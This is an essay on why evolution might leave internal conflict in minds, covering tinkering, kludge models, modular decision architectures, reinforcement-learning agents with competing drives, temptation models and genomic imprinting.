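In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the biologist François Jacob (1977) explains why a better variant may be unavailable by comparing natural selection to a tinkerer. An engineer works from a plan, with materials and tools made for the job, whereas a tinkerer has no definite plan and uses whatever is available, such as a broken chair to make a radio cabinet. Lungs, for example, began in freshwater fish that lived in stagnant pools and swallowed air. The fish absorbed oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. Selection favoured those with more surface area there, and pouches of the oesophagus eventually became lungs.

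Jacob thought the human brain was another example. In his account, the neocortex grew rapidly on top of an older mammalian system that controlled emotions and bodily drives, but it did not take complete control. He compared this to putting a jet engine on an old horse cart, and said it was no surprise that conflicts occurred.

This part of the lecture relied on the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's idea that the brain evolved by stacking new layers on old ones that stayed the same. Specialists in brain evolution have largely given up this idea. Old regions kept evolving, and other vertebrates have counterparts of the neocortex. The general point about tinkering requires only that each change start from what is already there, so it does not depend on MacLean's idea.

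But tinkering often gives good results. Jacob notes that octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved very similar eyes, though the light-detecting cells point towards the light in octopuses and away from it in vertebrates. *Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution*, a history of the metaphor, reports that Darwin used the metaphor to describe how evolution proceeds, while Jacob connected it with the imperfections of organisms. That connection needs further argument, since something made from old parts may still work very well.

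Jacob's best evidence that selection can leave flaws in place concerns pregnancy. He cites estimates that half of all human conceptions end in miscarriage, many of them in the first three weeks, and that many of these embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes. Reproduction is central to fitness, and selection has had millions of years to improve it, so even a harmful flaw can persist for a very long time.

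### Improvements that need several changes at once

Sometimes a change helps only after another change has spread. *Read the Sequences* gives the example of a variant B that gives a 5 per cent reproductive advantage to people who also have variant A and no advantage to anyone else. If everyone has A, a new copy of B has a 10 per cent chance of spreading. If only 1 person in 100 has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. B probably won't spread until A is common, and if A is useless by itself, A may never become common.

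Biologists often picture natural selection as movement across a landscape in which height represents fitness. *Gary Marcus’s Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, an essay on the psychologist's book, explains that a population at the top of one hill can be unable to reach a higher one because it would first have to cross a valley of lower fitness.

Two opposed desires could be stuck on such a hill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best net urge to eat has a strength of 6. People have an appetite of strength 10 and an aversion to overeating of strength 4, so they eat the right amount but feel pulled both ways. Maintaining the aversion lowers fitness by 0.1 per cent. People would be slightly fitter with an appetite of 6 and no aversion.

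Suppose fitness falls by 0.1 per cent times the square of the urge's distance from 6. Losing the aversion alone leaves an urge of 10, and reducing the appetite to 6 alone leaves an urge of 2. Either change alone lowers fitness by 1.6 per cent, while making both would raise it by only 0.1 per cent.

Small changes avoid the fitness valley, but their benefit is too small for selection to reliably overcome drift. Weakening the aversion by 0.125 slightly reduces the burden of maintaining it but makes people eat slightly too much. The net gain in fitness is about 0.0000156, the most that any reduction in the aversion alone can achieve. This is less than a third of the drift threshold for a population of 10,000. Because large changes are harmful and small ones are nearly neutral, the two desires may go on opposing each other indefinitely, even though people eat exactly the right amount.

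The economists Frenkel, Heller and Teper, in *The Endowment Effect as Blessing*, model two real biases in this way. The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because one owns it. The winner's curse is the tendency to overpay in an auction, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. If one bias makes people too reluctant to trade and the other makes them too eager, a person with both may do better than a person with only one. In the model, such biases survive for a long time even when they only partly offset each other, and even though a fully rational person would do better than anyone else.

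Selection may also be unable to find some improvements in any realistic amount of time. *The computational complexity of progress*, a forum post, describes work by Artem Kaznatcheev, who treats evolution as an algorithm that searches for the genome that replicates best. Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. Kaznatcheev applies this to evolution and concludes that some features are easy to evolve, while others are out of reach on the timescale of a planet. It is therefore risky to assume that selection must have found a better way to handle conflicting desires, although this conclusion doesn't show whether that problem is one of the hard ones.

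### Ely's model of kludges

In *Kludged*, Ely (2011) presents a model of evolution in which improvements tend to be kludges, small adaptations that compensate for a basic flaw in a design without removing it. Ely uses the model to question economists' frequent assumption that evolution made our decisions efficient, which would mean that the details of how the brain reaches them don't matter.

van den Akker (2021), in a blog post about a 2007 draft of the paper, quotes Ely's account of how kludges arise. An organism becomes more complex and meets new problems that its inherited structure does not suit. A kludge patches the mismatch. But the kludge makes sense only because the flaw is there, so it ties the organism more closely to the flaw and creates a need for further kludges, or eventually for a complete redesign. The aversion to overeating in the last example is a kludge of this kind, since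 it is useful only as long as the appetite is too strong.

In the model in Ely's draft, an organism has computational steps that can be allocated in different ways, and each gene mutates independently with a fixed probability μ. With probability *q*, the organism gains two more steps, which are placed as well as possible given where the old steps are. Otherwise it gains none, but some of its existing steps may be reallocated. Variants then compete only on how well they do now. Ely proves that if μ is below 1/6 and *q* is above zero, the organism has a positive probability of being kludged forever.

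According to the published abstract, behaviour can remain suboptimal for ever even though arbitrarily large innovations occur infinitely often. A simplified calculation (not Ely's own) shows how this can happen. Suppose that a redesign has to change every step added so far, all at once, and that each step changes with probability 0.1. The first patch adds two steps, so each attempt at a redesign succeeds with probability 0.01. After the second patch there are four steps to change and the probability falls to 0.0001, and after the third it is 0.000001. If the organism gets ten attempts between patches, the chance that a redesign ever succeeds is only about 10 per cent. Large changes still happen, and can involve more and more steps as the organism grows, but they almost never produce the required redesign.

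The result depends on complexity continuing to grow. If the organism stopped adding steps after the first patch, its chance would stay at 0.01 per attempt and a redesign would eventually be certain. The rules quoted from the draft let organisms add and move steps but never lose them, whereas real lineages do lose parts, as cave fish have lost their eyes. The limit on μ is much easier to meet, because real mutation rates are far below one in six. Assuming that new steps go in the best available places favors evolution, so the result does not depend on badly made patches.

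Van den Akker concludes that we are much more likely to be kludged than to become optimal, but Ely's theorem doesn't support so strong a claim. It establishes only that the probability of lasting inefficiency is positive. That probability could be 90 per cent or 1 per cent, and the lasting loss could be small. The theorem also concerns inefficiency in general, and an organism could be inefficient without having conflicting desires. It does refute the claim that selection *must* produce an efficient decision-maker given enough time. To apply it to a particular conflict, one would have to show that the conflict comes from a patch on an older flaw.

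### What "absence of selection" could mean

Natural selection probably acts against most internal conflicts, since indecision takes time and sometimes leads to the worse choice. A literal "absence of selection against internal conflict" would mean that *s* is zero, either because the conflict never affects what people do or because what they do differently never affects how many descendants they have. This may be true of a few conflicts, such as a brief pang about a choice already made.

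The phrase could also mean that selection against conflict was real but weak, so drift overwhelmed it or conditions changed before it finished. The calculations of fitness loss and time support this reading.

A conflict may also persist despite selection against it, because whatever produces it also does some good and is selected for that reason. Dawkins suggests that moths fly into candles because they steer by keeping a constant angle to a light, which takes them in a straight line if the light is the moon or a star, but in a spiral if it is a nearby flame. Selection presumably acts against flying into flames. But the ability to tell candles from stars might have drawbacks that outweigh its benefit, and then the fatal habit would persist however long selection had to work. The same would be true of an internal conflict that was useful in itself, or that came with something useful. The benefit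 might not preserve the conflict for ever, though. Dawkins points out that when a gene has one good effect and one bad, selection can favour other genes that separate them.

Comparing species with different population sizes is one way to tell these possibilities apart. In a species with an effective population size of a million, as some fruit flies have, the drift threshold is 0.0000005. A fitness loss of 0.00001 from conflict would be twenty times that threshold, but below the threshold in humans. If weak selection explains internal conflict, species with very large populations should have less of it, other things being equal. If there is no selection, or if a benefit outweighs the harm, population size should matter much less. But flies and people differ in many other ways, and it would be difficult to measure conflict the same way in both.

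Without such tests, researchers can easily mistake one possibility for another. The essay on Marcus's book notes that an apparent flaw in the mind might be a kludge, an adaptation to a problem we have not recognised, or a trade-off in which improving one feature would make another worse. Dawkins agrees with biologists who treat "natural selection has bungled again" as a last resort, because researchers who accept it too early will stop looking for a function. Anyone who argues from separate desires should therefore claim only that selection against many conflicts was weak or had no better variant to work with, and should argue this for one conflict at a time.

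### Hesitating in front of a predator

One objection is that selection should have removed internal conflict wherever it did the most harm. A forager who can't decide whether to flee a lion or go for a meal may be killed. If such hesitation killed even one young person in a thousand, a variant that prevented it would have an *s* of about 0.001, twenty times the drift threshold. The variant would need 20,000 generations to spread, and our ancestors faced predators for far longer than that.

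Defenders of the argument can accept the calculation. It shows that selection would have removed paralysis, because the delay in acting killed people, but not that it would have removed either desire. A mechanism that quickly settles which act a person performs will save the forager's life even if he still wants the meat while he runs. He would do worse without that desire, since the lion may leave and he will still need to eat.

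The reply has a limit, because a desire that has lost can still be a distraction. Selection seems to have done something about that too, as frightened people often lose their appetite for a while. (Standing still is also not always a sign of indecision. Many animals freeze when they detect a predator, because movement would give them away.)

If this is right, we would expect people to spend less time torn between desires when delay is more dangerous. The student choosing between her friends and her exam can take all afternoon to decide, and selection for quick decisions was much weaker in situations like hers than in the forager's.

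## Internal conflict as the best design under limits

Several biologists and economists have argued that internal conflict can be part of the best design available, rather than a flaw that persisted because selection against it was weak. Real minds have limited knowledge and brain tissue, and among the designs possible within those limits, the one with the highest fitness may contain conflict. They don't claim the same of a mind without such limits.

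To apply this argument to people, one would have to show mathematically that a mind with a certain limit does best with a design that contains conflict. One would also need historical evidence that human ancestors had that limit and that selection came close to the best design. The mathematical models establish only the first claim, so they don't show that human conflict is optimal.

### Too many situations for a small brain

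Livnat and Pippenger showed mathematically that a decision-making structure made of conflicting agents can be optimal under physiological limits. They call these agents "selfish", even though the whole structure has a single purpose.

An invented example shows how a limit on size could favour such a design. Suppose an animal has five needs (food, water, warmth, sleep and safety), each at one of ten levels of urgency, and must choose which to attend to. The most direct design is a table that lists the right choice for every combination of levels, which takes 10⁵, or 100,000, entries. If the animal's brain has room for only 50 entries, the table doesn't fit, but five small units do. Each unit uses ten entries to score the benefit of attending to one need at each level of urgency, and the animal attends to the need with the highest score.

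If the benefit of attending to one need never depends on the others, this animal always makes the right choice, so the five units are optimal for a brain of that size. Yet each unit tracks only one need. The food unit's score rises with hunger no matter how thirsty the animal is, and a high food score makes the animal less likely to drink.

Real needs interact. For instance, eating dry food makes a thirsty animal thirstier. Because of such interactions, the five units would sometimes produce the wrong choice. The large table would do better, but the animal has no room for it.

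It is debatable whether these units are opposed sub-agents in Spurrett's sense. They rank the animal's options differently, and each affects the outcome. But no unit can exaggerate its score or interfere with another, so one could also describe them as five steps in a single calculation.

*Resource allocation in the brain* presents a related economic model that comes closer to a real struggle. A coordinator divides limited resources between brain systems that perform different tasks. The coordinator can't observe how much each system needs, so it relies on their requests. The best arrangement is to cap each system's share and lower the cap when the other system requests more. Competition between the systems is an assumption of this model, whereas Livnat and Pippenger set out to explain how competing agents could arise.

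They also conclude that conflict can emerge within a collective even when selection acts only on the collective. If so, finding opposed parts in a mind does not show that those parts, or the genes behind them, benefit from different outcomes.

### Learning with a separate part for each need

Researchers have also built artificial learners with one part per need. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two programs that learned by trial and error. Each program had to keep four internal quantities, comparable to blood sugar or body water, close to a target of 5. The quantities started at 0.5, and each fell by 0.004 at every step. The simulated world was a small grid with a different resource concentrated around each corner, and a program could detect only the resources on its own square and the eight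 squares around it. A program that stayed in one corner would meet one need while the other three quantities ran down.

Both programs used deep Q-networks, a technique from the 2010s in which a neural network learns to estimate how much future reward each possible move will bring. One program had a single network, rewarded for reducing a combined measure of all four deviations. The other had four networks, each rewarded only for bringing its own quantity closer to the target.

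The modular program chose each move by adding up the four networks' estimates for each direction and usually taking the direction with the highest total. Suppose that one network gives north 3, east 2 and south 0, a second gives north 0, east 2 and south 3, and the other two give every direction 0. East has the highest total, 4, so the program would usually go east, although neither of the first two networks rates it highest.

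The comparison did not favor the modular program in size or discount rate. Both programs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and both used the discount rate for future rewards that had worked best for the single network.

Learning programs usually need a period of random moves to learn what their world contains. The single network did better when this period was longer, but the modular program matched or beat the best single networks with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues think the four networks in effect explored for one another. When the program moved toward one resource, the networks for the other three also learned about places that their own estimates would not have led it to.

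In another test, halfway through the 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed one of the quantities at 20, a level neither program had encountered. The single network's control over the other three deteriorated and did not clearly recover, while the modular program kept them stable.

This second result is less convincing, because the single network's reward formula put it at a disadvantage. The formula raises each deviation to the fourth power, adds the four results and takes the square root. A quantity stuck at 20 is 15 units from its target, so it adds 15⁴, or 50,625, to the sum. Correcting another quantity that is off by one unit then brings a reward of only about 0.002, compared with 1 if the other three quantities were on target. The modular program's rewards did not shrink like this. The single network may have failed because its rewards were so small, and a better comparison would give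 it the plain sum of the four separate rewards.

The journal article that followed, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in various simulated environments. It also reports that the modular programs still coped well as the number of needs increased, and suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long described humans as made up of "multiple selves".

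Later papers discuss the modular design but do not settle whether it is better. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises the results as suggesting that the modular design is more efficient in complex environments. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes the modular design but uses a single learner for a problem with two resources, because it aims to imitate an autonomous biological agent. The most useful check would be an independent comparison using newer learning methods, since a single learner that explores well without modules might gain little from being divided into them.

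The four networks are close to being opposed sub-agents, because each has its own reward and influences where the program goes. But the researchers built in this division from the start, so they showed that it can help a learner, not that selection would produce it.

### Why a visible steak is harder to refuse

A mind may also be limited in what it knows. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels ask why the appeal of one option often depends on options a person doesn't choose. A salad is less attractive when a steak is grilling nearby, and cashews are harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry.

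In their model, an individual makes one decision, such as whether to eat a piece of food. If she accepts the food, she succeeds (which could mean surviving long enough to reproduce) with probability *p*. If she refuses it, she succeeds with probability *q*. She doesn't know *p* or *q*, but she observes a signal about each and converts it into an estimate.

The crucial assumption is that she must convert every signal by the same rule, even though some signals are more reliable than others. Selection cannot give her the background knowledge to tell which ones are more reliable. Samuelson and Swinkels argue, much as Rayo and Robson do, that tastes are far easier to inherit than knowledge. A mutation can easily make people like carrots a little more, but it would be much harder for one to make them understand vitamin A.

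If she judged her chances correctly, a desire for success alone would lead to the best choices. Because she doesn't, it helps to give her a liking, *y*, for the act of eating itself. She then eats whenever

*y* + (her estimate of *p*) − (her estimate of *q*) > 0.

In one of their examples, *q* is always 1/3, but her signal about it is uninformative, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. *p* is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but she observes it perfectly. If she trusts both signals and has no liking for eating, she succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The best liking is 1/3, which raises this to about 52.5 per cent. If she knew *q*, she would succeed about 55.6 per cent of the time, so the liking makes up for part of her ignorance.

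So far this resembles Rayo and Robson's account of inherited likings. Internal conflict arises when the same liking applies in different situations and a woman's judgement is better in some than in others. Samuelson and Swinkels contrast hunting for meat with eating meat that is already there. Migration routes and hunting methods changed quickly in the past, but people could learn about the changes. The risk of famine was more stable, and several years of plenty were poor evidence that the next year would be safe. So a woman who thought a hunt was too dangerous was quite likely to be right, but she was more likely to be wrong if she thought food was so plentiful that she could leave a steak uneaten.

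No single liking for steak suits both situations. A strong liking would send her on hunts that she rightly thinks are too dangerous, and a weak one would let her pass up food she should eat. The model's solution is a moderate liking for eating steak, combined with a penalty for not eating a steak that is in front of her.

In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the best liking is 1/8 and the best penalty is 1/4, so the total push towards eating is 1/8 when she would have to hunt for the steak and 3/8 when it is there. If the two situations are equally common, the penalty raises her chance of success by about 0.3 percentage points compared with the best single liking. That is a proportional advantage of about 0.005, or a hundred times the drift threshold for a population of 10,000. The real advantage could be much smaller, because they chose the figures for illustration and the individual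 in the example makes only one decision in her life.

### Avoiding a temptation that one would resist

The penalty explains some familiar self-control problems. Suppose a woman on a diet has this liking of 1/8 and this penalty of 1/4. The table shows the total value to her of each of three outcomes, under two invented sets of beliefs about her chances.

| Outcome | She puts her chances at 0.5 if she eats and 0.7 if she doesn't | She puts her chances at 0.4 if she eats and 0.8 if she doesn't |
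|---|---|---|
| No steak in sight, and she goes without | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| She eats steak | 0.625 | 0.525 |
| Steak in sight, and she refuses it | 0.45 | 0.55 |

With the beliefs in the middle column, she goes without steak at home, where it is out of sight in the freezer, but eats it in a steakhouse. If she foresees this, she will prefer to stay at home. With the beliefs in the right-hand column, she refuses steak in the steakhouse too, but she is still worse off there than at home, so she has a reason to avoid even a temptation she knows she would resist.

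Impatience doesn't explain this well. A person who gives too much weight to the present gains from blocking a future choice only if she expects to make it badly. The penalty can also cause trouble when no delay is involved, as when someone wants the cashews out of the room for the next ten minutes.

Samuelson and Swinkels apply their theory to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without going to them. In the theory, removing an option helps only if it makes the option less tempting. The ropes didn't make the sirens quieter, so either Ulysses was impatient in the economists' sense, or knowing that he couldn't reach the sirens made staying away less painful.

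Whether the woman's choices are inconsistent depends on how her options are counted. If the options are "eat steak" and "go without", the middle column describes someone who goes without at home and eats in the steakhouse, and no single ranking of two options allows both. But if going without counts as a different option when the steak is in sight, one ranking of three options fits everything she does. The model contains no opposed sub-agents, because she maximizes one utility function throughout. Samuelson and Swinkels do, however, compare her to a parent who avoids ice-cream parlours because the children will make a fuss, and joke that the children could be replaced with a part of the brainstem.

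The theory can also explain feelings that don't respond to what a person knows. Suppose that each crossing of a swamp full of poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and that walkers see no other sign of danger. A poisonous mushroom is twice as deadly on a single occasion, killing 2 in 1,000 people who eat it, but it makes the rest ill. Someone who wrongly believes that the swamp is safe has about a 63 per cent chance of dying within 1,000 crossings, while someone who is wrong about the mushroom will probably be sick once and never eat it again. Selection should therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists when people hear that a swamp is safe. A person who believes the report but is still afraid will feel torn.

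In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, being tempted by a steak is useful in the environment where that temptation evolved, so they argue that the conflict is neither an evolutionary error nor simply the result of mismatch. They accept mismatch as an explanation of why so many people now struggle not to overeat, but think it can't explain why a steak in view has a different effect from a steak in the freezer.

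The weakest part of the theory is the need for a penalty for refusing a visible steak. Selection could instead have made a visible steak more enjoyable to eat than one obtained by hunting. An extra reward of 1/4 would produce the same choice in front of the steak as a penalty of 1/4, but would give nobody a reason to avoid the steakhouse. The model excludes this possibility by requiring the pleasure of eating to be the same in both situations, while allowing the displeasure of refusing to differ. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can attach different utilities to only a limited number of acts. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why selection would adjust the displeasure of refusing rather than the pleasure of eating.

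Their theory also makes no simple prediction about when temptation will be strongest. In most of their examples, it is stronger where people's information is worse. But they also construct a case in which the best design leaves decisions alone where information is relatively poor and interferes where it is better. The best design depends on how people err when they are close to indifferent, which can differ from how they err on average.

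### Two advisers and a decider

Evolution might also favor a design with internal conflict because it withstands damage well. The working paper *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) compares two ways of arranging three modules. In the unitary design, all three modules are connected to one another and produce one response together. In the modular design, two advisory modules with no direct connection to each other each recommend an act. The third module has its own target act, and the individual performs whichever recommended act is closer to that target.

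All three modules begin with the act that is best for fitness, and harmful mutations occasionally alter one of them. Every mutation affects behaviour in the unitary design, but a single mutation has no effect in the modular design. If it damages one adviser, the other still recommends the best act and the deciding module selects it. If it damages the deciding module, both advisers still recommend the best act, so the deciding module has no other act to select.

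Two mutations also do less harm in the modular design. In the smallest version of the model, the second mutation has a one in three chance of hitting the same module as the first, in which case the individual still performs the best act. Otherwise, the two mutations do as much harm as one does in the unitary design. If each effective mutation lowers fitness by 1 per cent, two mutations lower fitness by about 2 per cent in a unitary individual and by about 0.67 per cent on average in a modular one.

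Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment the modular population grows faster in the long run, even if its design saves no energy. But this advantage has to be small. Suppose each individual has one breeding period and a fraction *q* of offspring receive a harmful mutation. Even in the unitary design, the rest are undamaged, so protection against mutations can increase long-run growth by at most about *q*. In the paper's numerical example *q* is 0.0001. An advantage of that size would be only twice the drift threshold for a population of 10,000, and the model doesn't include drift. A modular brain might gain more by saving energy, since it has fewer connections to maintain.

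In the proof, Bisin and Iantchev also assume that individuals mate with others of the same design, which avoids the complications of sexual reproduction. Children who inherit a mixture of genes from two different designs might not receive three modules that work well together. In an appendix, they consider the opposite extreme, random mating.

The modular design allows a great deal of disagreement between modules. In the numerical example with a stable environment, 63 per cent of the population have modules set to different acts, yet virtually everyone performs the best one. The disagreement here does no good in itself. It consists of damaged backups that selection does not remove because they have no effect on behaviour. So although the modular design is better than its rival, the conflict within it persists because removing it would bring no benefit, as in the argument from weak selection.

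The advisers compete as motives do, by recommending different acts, but neither can obstruct the other, so they are not clearly opposed sub-agents. Each individual also has a fixed way of acting, so the model does not produce inconsistent choices by one individual. However, Bisin and Iantchev show that their design can approximate Thaler and Shefrin's planner and doer. In that case, the two advisers represent different degrees of self-control, and the deciding module selects the recommendation closer to the planner's best compromise.

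### Disagreement as insurance

Conflict might be useful in itself if the environment changes in ways that individuals can't detect. Suppose that one behaviour yields 2 surviving offspring in a wet year and 0.4 in a dry year, while another does the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally common, and nobody can predict them. If everyone in a lineage adopts the first behaviour, a wet year and a dry year multiply its numbers by 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, and it dies out in the long run. If half of each generation adopts each behaviour, the lineage averages 1.2 offspring every year and grows by 44 per cent over two years.

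Internal conflict could provide this insurance if relatives with the same conflicting advisers settled the conflict differently. Bisin and Iantchev argue that conflict does spread risk across a population. In their model, the modular design is too imprecise to register small changes in the environment. When such a change favors a new act, a population whose modules all agree on the old act is at a disadvantage. If some individuals already have a module set to the new act, fewer mutations are needed before they perform it.

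In their numerical example, two environments alternate every generation. A different specialised act is best in each environment, and an intermediate act is second best in both. About 78 per cent of the population have conflicting modules, and in any generation between 45 and 90 per cent perform an act that is not the best one at the time. Some individuals have a module with the right act for each environment but still perform the intermediate act in both.

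The figures in the example show that disagreement can survive, but they are weaker evidence that it helps. A specialised act multiplies a lineage's numbers by 1.03 in the right environment and by about 0.989 in the wrong one, while the intermediate act multiplies them by 1.0094 in each generation. Both give 1.019 over two generations. Mutations aside, all three acts do equally well over a full cycle, so selection never permanently eliminates any of them. The lineage in the wet and dry years did better because every generation split between two acts. In Bisin and Iantchev's model, by contrast, descendants act differently from their ancestors only after new mutations, which are rare.

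A changing environment can also favour the unitary design, which is better at detecting small changes. Bisin and Iantchev prove that the modular design is still the better one if its precision is above some critical level, and the worse one if it is too imprecise. They don't estimate that level for real brains.

### Finding out which limits mattered

A modeller who can choose any limit can make almost any behaviour look like the best design, so each limit needs its own evidence. Bisin and Iantchev offer some evidence that connections in the brain use a lot of energy, citing an estimate that signalling between nerve cells accounts for more than three quarters of the brain's energy use. They also cite a study of two patients with extensive damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. Unlike the comparison subjects, these patients showed no special aversion to losing money, though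 they still disliked gambles with widely varying results. This suggests that partly separate systems contribute to such decisions, but it doesn't show that the separation evolved because it protected our ancestors from mutations.

Different limits also lead to different predictions. If temptation corrects for poor judgement about food, it should occur even in conditions like the ones it evolved in. A forager who has decided not to eat should find meat harder to refuse when it is in front of her than when it is a day's walk away. If temptation comes only from mismatch, she should have much less trouble refusing it. A brain with separate units for separate needs should have more trouble when the needs interact in complicated ways, whether or not the situation is new.

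## Genes with different interests in one body

Some biologists think that a person's actions are often better for some of their genes than for others, and that this affects the mind. Separate desires, weak selection and small brains could all produce internal conflict without this difference. In 1987 W. D. Hamilton, who developed the theory of inclusive fitness, wrote that people are "not even in principle the consistent wholes" that some philosophers take them for. He thought this might comfort people who face agonising decisions. Robert Trivers went further and wrote that people "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self", which are often in conflict. Spurrett notes that Trivers also described these selves as internal voices and thought they might deceive each other.

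A person's mother and father have different relatives, so behaviour that helps the mother's relatives can spread copies of the genes that came from her without spreading copies of the genes that came from the father. When biologists write of a gene's "interests", they need only mean that a gene has an interest in a behaviour if versions of the gene that promote the behaviour become more common as a result. The population geneticist Brian Charlesworth once complained that genes do not "want" anything. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, reply that it is still useful to ask what a gene would do if it were trying to spread, as long as someone then checks the answer with a mathematical model.

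### Helping a half-sister

Haig illustrates the argument with a man called Bob and his half-sister Maddy, who have the same mother but different fathers. Bob can give Maddy a benefit *B* at a cost to himself of *C*, both measured in expected offspring.

A gene that Bob got from his mother has a one in two chance of being in Maddy too, so helping her spreads such genes if *B*/2 > *C*, or *B* > 2*C*. A gene that Bob got from his father has no chance of being in Maddy through recent descent, so no benefit to her can make up for any cost to him. If a gene has the same effect whichever parent it came from, selection depends on the average of these two chances, which is one in four, and favours helping only if *B* > 4*C*.

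The table shows the net gain or loss to each kind of gene when *C* is 1.

| Benefit to Maddy | Genes from Bob's mother | Genes from Bob's father | Genes whose effect doesn't depend on origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 6 | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |

In the first row, all of Bob's genes do better if he keeps what he has. In the other two rows, his mother's genes gain from his generosity and his father's genes lose. Haig gave an earlier version of the middle row when he asked whether Haldane should have died to save three half-brothers on his mother's side. The traditional answer is no, because Haldane would save an average of three quarters of a copy of each of his genes and lose one copy. But he would save an average of one and a half copies of each gene he inherited from his mother.

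If Maddy were Bob's full sister, a gene he inherited from either parent would have a one in two chance of being in her, and there would be no conflict. The conflict arises only over relatives who are more closely related to a person through one parent than through the other. Mothers are the most important case. A foetus that takes more food from its mother grows better, but the mother may then have fewer children later. Those children will carry many of the foetus's maternal genes, but none of its paternal genes if they have a different father. So selection on paternal genes favours taking more from the mother than selection on maternal genes does.

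### How origin can affect what a gene does

This matters only if a gene's effect can depend on which parent it came from. For most genes it doesn't, but in mammals some genes carry chemical marks from the egg or sperm that affect how active they are in the child, which is called genomic imprinting. Often one parent's copy is completely inactive. The marks last for the child's life in most of its cells, but the body replaces them when it makes its own eggs or sperm. A woman who got a gene from her father therefore passes it on to her children as a maternal gene.

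Spurrett cites estimates of between 100 and 1,000 imprinted genes in humans. Silencing one copy of a gene leaves the body without a backup if the other copy is faulty, so biologists have looked for a benefit that could outweigh this risk. Haig proposes that selection favours different levels of activity in maternal and paternal copies. In his model of a gene that helps a foetus get more from its mother, the stable result is one silent copy and one active copy.

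Population geneticists were not satisfied with Haig's model because it ignored details such as how the intermediate stages would have fared. Ågren and Patten report that fuller genetic models have since confirmed that imprinting can evolve when relatives share maternal and paternal genes unequally, and that most of the data fit Haig's theory well. But some imprinted genes still have no plausible explanation of this kind, and Haig has acknowledged that some may never have one.

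### Evidence from growth

The clearest case is a pair of mouse genes. The paternal copy of *Igf2* makes a growth factor that causes cells to divide. The maternal copy of *Igf2r* makes a protein that binds to this growth factor and breaks it down. Mice are smaller if *Igf2* is inactive, and larger if both copies of it are active instead of only the paternal one. When both genes work normally, their effects largely cancel out. If all of a body's genes gained from the same rate of growth, it would be hard to explain why the body makes a growth factor and destroys much of it. However, *Igf2r* is not imprinted in primates, so humans do not have this exact pair of opposed genes.

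A second test compared two species of mice. One is promiscuous, and its litters often have several fathers. In the other, a single male fathers the whole litter, and the female usually stays with him for the next. Haig's theory predicts that paternal genes in the promiscuous species have been under stronger selection to take more from the mother, because her later young are more likely to have another father. Paul Vrana, working in Shirley Tilghman's laboratory, crossed the two species in both directions. The young were unusually large when the father was from the promiscuous species and unusually small when the mother was. Both crosses produced young with half their genes from each species, so the mix alone could not explain the difference. The mothers' bodies also differed between the crosses, but Haig reports that Vrana traced most of the effect to imprinted genes.

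Imprinting also seems to have appeared at about the same time as live birth. Randy Jirtle and Keith Killian of Duke University found it in marsupials but not in the egg-laying platypus, at least in the genes they examined.

Haig's work on pregnancy also offers a different explanation for some of the flaws that Jacob attributed to tinkering. Haig asks why the heart works well for 60 or 70 years while pregnancy so often goes wrong, although both are essential to reproduction. His answer is that a heart serves one individual, whereas pregnancy involves two, and selection on the foetus favours taking more from the mother than selection on the mother favours giving. He points to the hormone human placental lactogen. The placenta releases about a gram of it a day into the mother's blood, with only minor effects, although hormones normally work in tiny amounts. He suggests that foetuses came to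 produce more of it as mothers became less sensitive to it. This doesn't explain miscarriages caused by the wrong number of chromosomes, Jacob's main example, but it does show that a flaw may persist because two strong selection pressures oppose each other, rather than because selection is weak.

### Evidence from the brain

Many imprinted genes are active in the brain. To learn what they do there, Keverne and colleagues (1996) experimented on mouse embryos. An embryo dies if all its genetic material comes from males, or all from females. The researchers therefore mixed cells of either kind with cells from normal embryos to make chimeras, animals that contain both. They labelled the cells to see where each kind ended up.

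Chimeras with extra maternal cells had smaller bodies but larger brains than normal mice, while those with extra paternal cells had larger bodies and smaller brains. The paternal cells were common in the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger, sex and body temperature, but rare in the cortex. The maternal cells contributed substantially to the cortex, especially the front, and little to the hypothalamus.

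Haig's theory predicts the differences in body size. The brain differences are much harder to interpret, because nobody has established why paternal genes would gain from a larger hypothalamus or maternal genes from a larger cortex. Burt and Trivers wrote that the meaning of these facts was mostly obscure, and Haig wrote in 2006 that too little was known for anything beyond "wild speculations".

Two rare human disorders involving the same cluster of imprinted genes bear more directly on behaviour. In Prader-Willi syndrome, the child lacks working paternal copies of some of these genes, often because part of the father's chromosome is missing or because both copies of the chromosome came from the mother. In Angelman syndrome, the maternal contribution is missing instead. Babies with Prader-Willi syndrome tend to be light at birth and sleepy, and they cry and suckle weakly. Babies with Angelman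 syndrome tend to be heavier and hyperactive. They often wake at night, and they smile and laugh a lot.

This looks like a conflict over the mother's effort, in which a baby without the paternal contribution demands too little. But children with Prader-Willi syndrome become ravenously hungry after weaning, which would not be predicted by a simple account in which some genes increase a child's demands and others reduce them. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret both syndromes, which also cause a range of cognitive problems. Disorders caused by missing or overactive genes are only indirect evidence of what those genes do in a healthy child.

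There is some evidence that imprinted genes also affect ordinary suckling and maternal care, and perhaps crying. All of this evidence concerns mothers and their young. The idea that imprinting explains why adults struggle over decisions is still a guess. Haig expects imprinted genes to influence broad tendencies and personality rather than individual decisions.

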